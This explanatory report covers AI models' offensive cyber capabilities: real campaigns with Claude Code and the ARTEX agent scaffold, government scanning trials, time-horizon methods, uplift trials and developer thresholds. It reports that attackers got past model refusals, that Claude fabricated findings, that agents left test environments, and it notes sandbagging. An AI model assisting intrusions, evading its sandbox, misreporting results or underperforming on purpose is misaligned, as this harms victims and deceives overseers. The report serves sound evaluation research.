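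The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger trial, limited to source code. Teams from nine government organisations used models to scan the code that the UK government publishes. In a month they made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical, including one that would have let an outsider run code on a system supporting an important digital service. The organisations have since fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

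The Centre doesn't say how many of the 407 findings an attacker could have used to get into the government's networks, and other protections already covered some of the weaknesses. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate, though it reports that agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them. One team had each of six agents challenge the previous one's conclusions, and a person still verified the result. The £13,000 excludes the labour of checking. But the code is public, so an attacker could have run the same scans and would have needed only one finding that worked.

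### The NCSC's judgement on real networks

In December 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. According to Help Net Security, he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

The NCSC is well placed to make that comparison, because it sees many real networks and helped review the design of Zero Energy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But "some share" could mean one company in fifty or one in two. The judgement is also about what the models could do. Haigh says the evidence does not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who watch a network for attacks.

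Mathur reports AISI's view that a real attacker must also get the model to cooperate despite its safeguards and its developer's monitoring, and must gain initial access, a step that the Zero Energy runs partly skipped.

Safeguards on commercial models may not hold attackers back for long. Haigh estimates that open-weight models are 4–6 months behind the best closed ones and expects some to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. The lag may be longer for whole intrusions, since GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on AISI's single tasks but not in a simulated attack.

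### What attackers did with models in 2025

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware linked to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. LameHug contained task descriptions in ordinary language and sent them to an open-weight model online, which turned them into commands. A MITRE engineer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* called the operation fairly primitive. People had scripted the attack in advance, and the model handled only the low-level steps, without making any decisions. Using the model made the malware harder to recognise, since a scan of the file would find no harmful code.

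That November, Anthropic described a much larger role for a model. It had found that a group it named GTG-1002, and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, including scanning networks, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting the captured data.

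People kept the most important decisions. They chose the targets and stepped in at about four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and to decide which data to take. The 80–90% figure therefore measures only the share of the work. An operator who makes five decisions while an agent runs hundreds of commands does very little of the work, but the attack might fail without those decisions.

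Claude also made up or overstated findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers criticised the report because it contained no technical indicators, such as network addresses or fingerprints of the attackers' files, that would let others confirm the account or look for the same group. It also left out the victims' names. Some critics pointed out that a company selling AI gains from the impression that its model is powerful. The criticism doesn't show that the campaign was invented, and Anthropic had access to the attackers' conversations with Claude that outsiders lacked. But the 80–90% figure is still Anthropic's own estimate of Claude's role.

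### Attacks with ARTEX in 2026

The best-documented cases of 2026 involve ARTEX, a scaffold that a developer calling himself Autumn-27 published in July for authorised penetration testing. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks and hands them to several agents, which use existing security tools. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene.

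ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses. In the installations the FBI analysed, attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI attributes this to the models' low cost, adequate ability and lack of visible safeguards. Attackers therefore did not wait for models like GPT-6 Astra. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

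The cases vary in how much is known about the outcome.

| Case | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, October | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised, or about 140 |
| South Korean banks | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
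| South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records, seven arrests |

These numbers come mainly from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In the ConnectWise case, attackers compromised a supplier of IT services to reach its customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this gave them access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but the FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) mentions only attempts to log in to them. The security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromises, or about 7% of the attempts. Counting all 2,250 as victims may therefore overstate the number of compromises by a factor of 14.

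Reports on Vapor Panda differ even more. iAfrica, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports at least nine compromised organisations. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike, but reports breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days. Out of 200 organisations, the success rate would be either 4.5% or 70%. The 140 targets may not be organisations, but until somebody reconciles the two figures, neither is a good measure of how well the attacks worked.

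The FBI says that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger model than those most ARTEX users chose, took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. The real intrusions were probably faster because their targets were much easier. ARTEX is most effective against systems that their owners neglect, such as supplier portals and old services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC found that such frameworks mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and careless configurations rather than new or even known software flaws. The FBI's figure also covers only some intrusions, so the typical one may have taken much longer.

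The American cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion after responding to numerous incidents. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency says that these frameworks don't change attackers' techniques but let them pursue more organisations and more routes at once. This makes the furniture maker a more likely target. A human attacker might not spend a day on a firm of thirty people, but an agent can try its forgotten order portal along with thousands of others.

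ARTEX does not seem to hide well, and models in the tests were also better at breaking in than at going unnoticed. The FBI says that ARTEX's noisy traffic can trigger alerts, but that defenders have little time to act on them. An automatic response is therefore more valuable than an alert that somebody reads the next morning.

Even the cost of the model may not limit some attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign that stole credentials for AI services. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to pay for the model that searched for more.

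None of these accounts shows how the work was divided between the agents and the people who ran them. The best evidence would be ARTEX's own records of each operation, but investigators have published little from them.

### Which attacks become public

An attack involving a language model becomes public only if somebody notices it, finds out that a model was used and decides to publish. Some kinds of attack are more likely than others to meet each of these conditions, so the known cases are a poor sample of all such attacks.

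Victims are more likely to notice noisy attacks than quiet ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and that victims discover 80 of the noisy ones and 10 of the quiet ones. Noisy intrusions would then make up 89% of the 90 known cases but only half of all intrusions. The observation that ARTEX makes a lot of noise may therefore partly reflect which attacks victims discover.

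Investigators are more likely to discover that attackers used a language model when the attackers relied on someone else's service or configured their own badly. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have left no record with a provider. Shivam reports that the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX dashboards and read the databases of 10 whose owners had misconfigured them. Those 10 are valuable evidence, but their owners were probably less careful than the rest. The other 2,547 systems can't all be attributed to attackers, since some may belong to people testing their own networks.

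Security companies have an interest in publicizing attacks because they sell protection against them, while victims often prefer to say nothing. Failed attacks rarely make news, which makes the technology look more successful than it is. When victims never learn that a model was involved, the attack isn't counted as AI-assisted, which has the opposite effect.

Officials sometimes attribute attacks to AI before investigators have finished their work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the British prime minister told Parliament in November that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government had not identified the tools or the methods, so the case is not yet evidence of what models can do.

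AI developers have better records of what their own agents do. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that in 2026 some of those agents left their test environments and reached outside systems.

Official statistics don't yet show how common AI-assisted attacks are. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just as attackers began to use ARTEX. IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but gives no number, and CISA didn't say how many incidents its warning was based on.

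The recorded cases prove that criminals and spies use agents against real organisations and sometimes succeed. Investigators can't tell from them what share of attacks involve a model or how often those attacks work. To estimate both, they would have to check a random sample of intrusions for signs of a model, including those where nobody suspected one, and collect records of failed attempts.

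## How test results become a measure of capability

Records of real attacks can't show how often models succeed, so most estimates of their ability come from tests. A test produces a list of successes and failures on particular tasks, which researchers have to turn into a number they can compare across years to measure how quickly models are improving. AISI uses the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate.

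### How to calculate a time horizon

METR developed the method for software tasks, and AISI applies it to its suite of single cyber tasks. Researchers first find out how long each task takes a skilled person. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Researchers then run the model on every task and record which attempts succeed.

Models usually succeed more often on tasks that people finish quickly. METR describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

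P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(T/t)))

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T is the 50% time horizon, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of T and s that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are 1 to 1 at 4 hours. Each halving of the length multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which take ln(4) / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings to reach. The 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours divided by 2^2.3, or about 48 minutes.

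| Time a skilled person needs | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 48 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 12 hours | 28% | 13% |

With the steeper slope, the same 4-hour model has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 48 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in the length of tasks they can do reliably. A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 0.7.

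AISI says it calculates horizons from success rates across the whole suite, but its May 2026 post doesn't name the curve. The example above therefore follows METR's method and may differ in detail from AISI's.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks are similar to those in the suite. That 16 minutes is the model's time horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is not a time horizon, because it measures how long the model worked rather than how long an expert would take.

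If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is 40% too long, every model's horizon is also 40% too long, but the rate of improvement stays the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks are too long, the newest models' horizons are overstated the most, and progress looks faster than it is. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so it can't rule out that those estimates are inflated.

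### How fast the horizon has grown

To measure the rate of improvement, AISI takes the most capable model at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to the horizons:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for the horizons at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer) in late 2024.

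Starting from 16 minutes, the best model would reach about 45 minutes a year later with a doubling time of 8 months, and about 94 minutes with one of 4.7 months. Some of the change between the two estimates may come from the choice of period, because AISI gives a starting date only for the February estimate.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

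Other researchers have found similar rates since 2024. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, which tracked models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Not stated | 8 months |
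| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters | Cyber | Not stated | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, as calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the last figure to 4 months. AISI also recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend on any one model. These checks are weaker evidence against an error that affects all the estimates, because the researchers tested many of the same models, often on the same kind of self-contained puzzle. In Peters' data, all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

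The horizons agree much less than the doubling times. Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models he tested. AISI found an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, which would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes if the slope were 0.6. Sonnet 4.5 may well have been better than the models Peters tested, but a gap of that size would take about a year and a half to close at the rate of progress Peters found. Differences in setup probably explain much of the gap. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times. A one-hour horizon on one suite is therefore a poor guide to the horizon the same model would have on another.

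### Why AISI's suite can no longer measure the best models

The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving those six on nearly every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks long enough to make it fail. If it never fails, every increase in T makes the observed results slightly more probable, so no value of T fits best. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. With the limit, models still fail often enough to calculate one, but the estimates for the newest models are very imprecise.

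AISI estimated this uncertainty with the bootstrap method. It drew tasks and runs at random from its own data 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the horizons each time. The upper limits for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were very high. The bootstrap also can't show how the models would do on kinds of task missing from the suite. By the Wilson method, a model that solves six out of six tasks could still fail on up to 39% of similar tasks.

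AISI's choice to measure time horizons at an 80% success rate helped keep the suite useful for longer. With a slope of 0.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 12 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 60 hours, far longer than any task in the suite.

Longer tasks would help only for a while. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, making the longest tasks twice as long keeps a suite useful for less than five extra months. It also requires a lot of skilled labour, since timing three experts on each of twenty 50-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours. According to a METR staff note (2026), many benchmarks that measure models against human ability are likely to become less useful as models get very good. AISI responded by building harder ranges, such as Zero Energy, and plans to add active defences to its tests.

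AISI's blog had published no newer doubling time by late October 2026. In December, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The Zero Energy results support the claim of rapid progress, at least for OpenAI's models, but don't provide a new doubling time. A suite that models nearly always solve also couldn't reveal a slowdown. The 4.7-month estimate therefore describes the period up to February 2026, and nobody knows how far it still holds.

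### What changes a score when the model stays the same

A larger token budget can raise a model's 50% horizon as much as switching to a newer model can. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus' trend since 2024.

Until late 2025, small token budgets were enough for testing because models soon stopped making progress. AISI found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps its trend comparable over time but favours models that work well with few tokens.

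A model can solve a task in one long attempt that it would fail in several short attempts using the same total number of tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a particular task varies little between attempts. If a task usually takes 20 million tokens, a model will probably fail all ten of its attempts if each stops at 2 million.

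Even when a model has enough tokens to finish a task, its score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. The model in the example has a 50% horizon of 4 hours with one attempt per task. If a task counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the model needs only a 13% chance on each attempt to have a 50% chance of solving it. On the same curve, it has a 13% chance on tasks of about 36 hours, so that becomes its 50% horizon. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would be smaller, but readers of a report that doesn't explain its scoring rule could still misjudge the horizon by a factor of several.

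Some comparisons of token budgets mix the effect of more tokens with the effect of a second attempt. This happens when researchers rerun only the tasks a model failed and give it more tokens the second time. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would raise its expected score from 50% to 75% this way, even if it used none of the extra tokens.

The scaffold affects how much a model can do with a given number of tokens. In AISI's tests with 50 million tokens, the models had a tool that condensed the earlier part of an attempt to fit the context window. AISI couldn't determine precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an experiment outside cybersecurity in which the cost of the same tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent configurations. Two teams that both allow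 10 million tokens may therefore be running very different tests.

Safeguards can even reverse the ranking of two models. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a test of the publicly available versions counts refusals as failures, Astra could therefore score lower than Sol, although Astra is clearly the better attacker with its safeguards off. The refusal rates apply to single requests, so they don't show how often OpenAI would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

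A model may also have read the solution to a task during training. This would distort trends as well as single scores, because newer models have had more opportunity to read about tasks from old public competitions. AISI reduces the problem by commissioning its own tasks and keeping them private, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are realistic or contain mistakes. The suite also changes over time (Digital Watch reported 95 tasks in the spring of 2026, one fewer than in July), so AISI is sensible to use a fixed set of 70 tasks for some comparisons.

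Mistakes in the test environment can raise or lower a score. The faulty router in Zero Energy gave the models an easier start. CyberScoop reported that AISI accidentally gave a model a task that was impossible because of a setup error. If one of AISI's six longest tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could score no more than 83% on them, and the lost points would look like a weakness in the model to anyone who saw only the scores.

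Models can also reach a goal through an unintended shortcut in a task or its environment, so researchers have to check how a model succeeded before counting the success as evidence of skill.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

If a model completes an attack and the researchers have checked how it did so, they know it can carry out that attack under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused, been given an unsuitable scaffold or been unlucky. It could also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

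Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model can break into a certain kind of network (all the inputs here are invented). If it can, the test has a 60% chance of revealing this, because the budget is tight. If it can't, there is a 2% chance that a mistake in the test will produce an apparent success. A success raises the probability that the model can break in from 50% to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%.

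Failure on a more thorough test is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability. If the researchers used a larger budget and a better scaffold, so that a capable model would succeed 95% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that the model is capable to 5%. The asymmetry between success and failure as evidence therefore depends on how hard the researchers tried to get the model to succeed.

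This matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In 2024 AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about offensive cyber capabilities. These arguments rely on the model's failures, so they require more demanding tests than arguments that a model can do something. AISI later gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer who tested only with the smaller budget could wrongly conclude that the model was below a level of concern.

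In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI could not tell whether models that got stuck on The Last Ones lacked cyber skills or lost track of a long plan, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The cause matters because a better scaffold might quickly fix the planning problem, for example by recording passwords and machines, while a lack of skill would probably require a better model. AISI also had not tuned its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

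A failure is stronger evidence of a model's limits if another model succeeds under the same conditions. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on it can't be due to an impossible task. Those failures are good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker in that setup, but not that it would fail with a different scaffold or a much larger budget.

Successes are also limited evidence, since a model that takes over a network with no security staff has shown only that it can take over such a network. But a later test with better tools can't undo that result, though it can easily overturn a conclusion drawn from failures.

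### What a report has to state

AISI wants evaluators to publish the limits they put on a model, including tokens, turns (the number of times an agent may act), cost and time. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a weak model from one that the researchers stopped too early. AISI notes that some organisations publish these limits, but that the practice is not yet consistent.

A joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI, 2024) illustrates what else belongs in such an account. It has separate sections on the agent's design, the number of attempts and their cost, the statistical uncertainty, the settings used to generate the model's answers, and the researchers' review of the transcripts (the records of what the model did). The review is particularly useful because it can reveal broken tasks and refusals that a success rate doesn't show.

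The chart captions in AISI's post on Mythos Preview list the test conditions. For the easier tasks, scores are averages of 10 runs for the older models and 5 for the newer ones, all with up to 2.5 million tokens. For the harder tasks, every score is an average of 5 runs with up to 50 million tokens. The newer models' scores on the easier tasks are therefore less precise than the older models', and comparing the easier tasks with the harder ones would mix results from two token limits.

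For an attack on a network, a report also needs to state where the attacker started, what counted as success, whether anyone was defending, how up to date the software was, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It needs to give the exact version of the model too, since two versions of Mythos Preview produced different results within weeks.

METR's note suggests that a single score is enough if the researchers allowed a reasonable amount of spending and more would barely change the result. If the score keeps rising with spending, the measure has to take that spending into account. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes publishing a curve of performance against computing power instead of a single number.

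Such curves are expensive to produce. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run of that length, this would cost more than $5,000 per model. The same paper found that 20 runs of only 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Short runs may therefore be enough to rank models, but they miss the tasks that a model solves only late in a long attempt, so researchers still need long runs to judge what a well-funded attacker could do.

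## Help to human attackers and the thresholds developers set

Zero Energy tested models that worked alone. An attacker can also use a model as an adviser, and the model's score when it works alone doesn't determine how much it helps the attacker. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model solves 60% of a set of tasks by itself and an attacker solves 30%. If the attacker misunderstands the model's answers, they will still solve only 30%. If they always use whichever solution works, and the model's successes are independent of theirs, they will solve 72%. They could solve even more if they and the model each supply steps that the other is missing.

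Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that evaluations have mostly tested AI on capture-the-flag tasks without human players, although in practice players may well work with agents.

### How an uplift trial works

Studies of uplift usually take the form of a randomised controlled trial, according to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026). Researchers randomly decide which participants get a model, and both groups attempt the same tasks:

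uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. Without it, researchers could mistake that advantage for an effect of the model.

Researchers need to report results for novices and experts separately. If a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 25% and experts' from 70% to 72%, the average uplift across two equal-sized groups is 11 percentage points, which describes neither group. Help for novices increases the number of people who can carry out an attack at all, while help for experts mostly lets existing attackers do more.

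### Meta's experiment with Llama 3

In an early experiment of this kind, Meta tested its open-weight model Llama 3 405B on 62 of its own employees (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with the model's help. The researchers counted how many phases of each attack the person completed, from reconnaissance to privilege escalation.

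With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack with or without the model. One expert said the AI was "as bad as I am" at the challenges, while some novices said it reduced their mental effort.

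Everyone used the model second, so the experiment was not a randomised trial. Participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. But some had less time in the second session because it ran into their meetings. Meta could have reduced the effect of practice by having half the participants use the model first.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could detect only large effects. It is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 did not turn novices into capable attackers within an hour, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. In 85 autonomous runs against a Windows machine, the Llama 3 models also failed every time they tried to exploit a flaw, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

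### A randomised trial from 2025 and 2026

Few trials have measured how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, and a RAND trial commissioned by AISI appears to be the only published randomised one from 2025 or 2026. In that trial, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026) gave 157 people three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

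Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how often participants completed a whole attack chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains.

An 18-point uplift would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect it. For example, if 38% of 39 novices with a model and 20% of 39 without one completed the chain (invented figures with the same difference), the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points. Researchers would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point uplift.

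The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to get started, without helping them equally at every later step. This fits the 2023 view that models were weaker at long operations. It also means a test of easy, early tasks would overstate how much these chatbots helped with a whole attack.

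Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison covers only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average and hide part of the speedup.

Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups to work around the refusals. The same models without safeguards might have helped them more.

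### From advice to delegation

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only when a process hung. In the earlier trial, people had up to eight hours and a chatbot from 2025, and nearly all failed the harder challenges.

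RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete such challenges. The agent's success makes that plausible, because stating a goal takes much less skill than understanding advice and carrying it out. But the researchers ran the agent themselves, against targets with no active defenders, so the retest did not measure how many novices would set it up correctly, notice a stalled process or recognise a false report of success. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, and the retest can't show how much each contributed.

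The retest shows how quickly an uplift trial can go out of date. When RAND published the trial in May 2026, publicly available agents could already do what its participants could not. A trial that gave novices current agents would show whether they can use that ability.

Data from a hacking competition suggest that human attackers may not benefit equally from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking practice. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams with agents did considerably better than experienced teams without them, but less skilled teams did worse with agents than without.

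This conflicts with RAND's tentative finding that novices gained more. RAND's participants got advice from chatbots, whereas the competition teams had to manage agents. The teams with agents may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. RAND's random assignment makes its comparison fairer, but its estimates are too imprecise to settle who benefits most.

Other researchers have studied people and models together without measuring uplift in this way. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) presents a case study of beginners who learned with an agent framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon combined automated tests with expert studies that kept a human in the loop.

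### Which stage of an attack becomes cheaper

An uplift trial shows whether AI helps people succeed more often at the tasks in the trial. The effect on attacks as a whole also depends on how demanding those tasks normally are for an attacker. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* therefore compares the stages of an attack to find where AI reduces the attacker's burden most, including the time, effort and knowledge required and the difficulty of repeating a step against many targets.

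The researchers compare their representative attack chains to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They use breach records and experts' estimates to identify the expensive stages, then test models on tasks from those stages and work out how much cheaper the models would make each attack.

Researching each recipient and writing the message is one expensive stage of a phishing campaign, but the software built by Heiding and colleagues does it for a few cents. Making the email even cheaper would save almost nothing, so the framework would direct attention to a later obstacle, such as a strong login.

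The same time saving makes much less difference in a full intrusion. The table gives invented working hours for an attack on our furniture maker. One model cuts the time for research and writing to almost nothing, and the other does the technical work inside the network ten times faster.

| Stage | By hand | Model for research and writing | Model for work inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the bookkeeper and write the email | 1 | Almost 0 | 1 |
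| Obtain her password and log in | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain higher-level permissions | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Reach other machines | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Find and copy the valuable files | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total hours | 60 | 59 | 19.5 |

The writing model does its own stage almost perfectly but saves about 2% of the work. The other model saves about two thirds. Finding and copying the files then takes up half of the remaining time, so further help would save the most time at that stage.

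Counting the hours a model saves understates how much it can help an attacker who lacks a necessary skill. Someone who can't gain the higher-level permissions an attack requires won't complete it, however much time they save on phishing emails. DeepMind researchers call help that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks "capability uplift", and help that makes attacks faster or more numerous "throughput uplift".

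Researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks involving avoiding detection, 30% in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. But success rates are only an indirect measure of how much the model saves attackers, since a model that solves 40% of tasks saves little if an expert has to check every answer. The model was limited to 30 commands per challenge, which may have cut off some longer attempts.

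By September 2026 the order of these skills had reversed, and GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploiting flaws than at evading detection in Irregular's isolated tests. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that staying hidden has become a more important bottleneck than writing an exploit. Evaluators therefore need to regularly revise which stages they test.

### How developers define dangerous capability

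AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The April 2025 version places a model at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice. Like DeepMind's reasoning about cost, this threshold concerns what currently limits attackers.

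OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two alternative conditions for rating a model Critical. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them "without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

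Either condition is enough. A model could be excellent at finding flaws but unable to navigate a large network, and its exploits would still be dangerous if a person could carry out the rest of the attack. Another model might find few zero-days but use stolen passwords and insecure settings to carry out a successful attack by itself.

Both conditions describe what the model can do on its own, so an uplift trial would do little to show that a model is Critical. "Many" and "hardened" are also open to interpretation, so two careful evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about the model's level.

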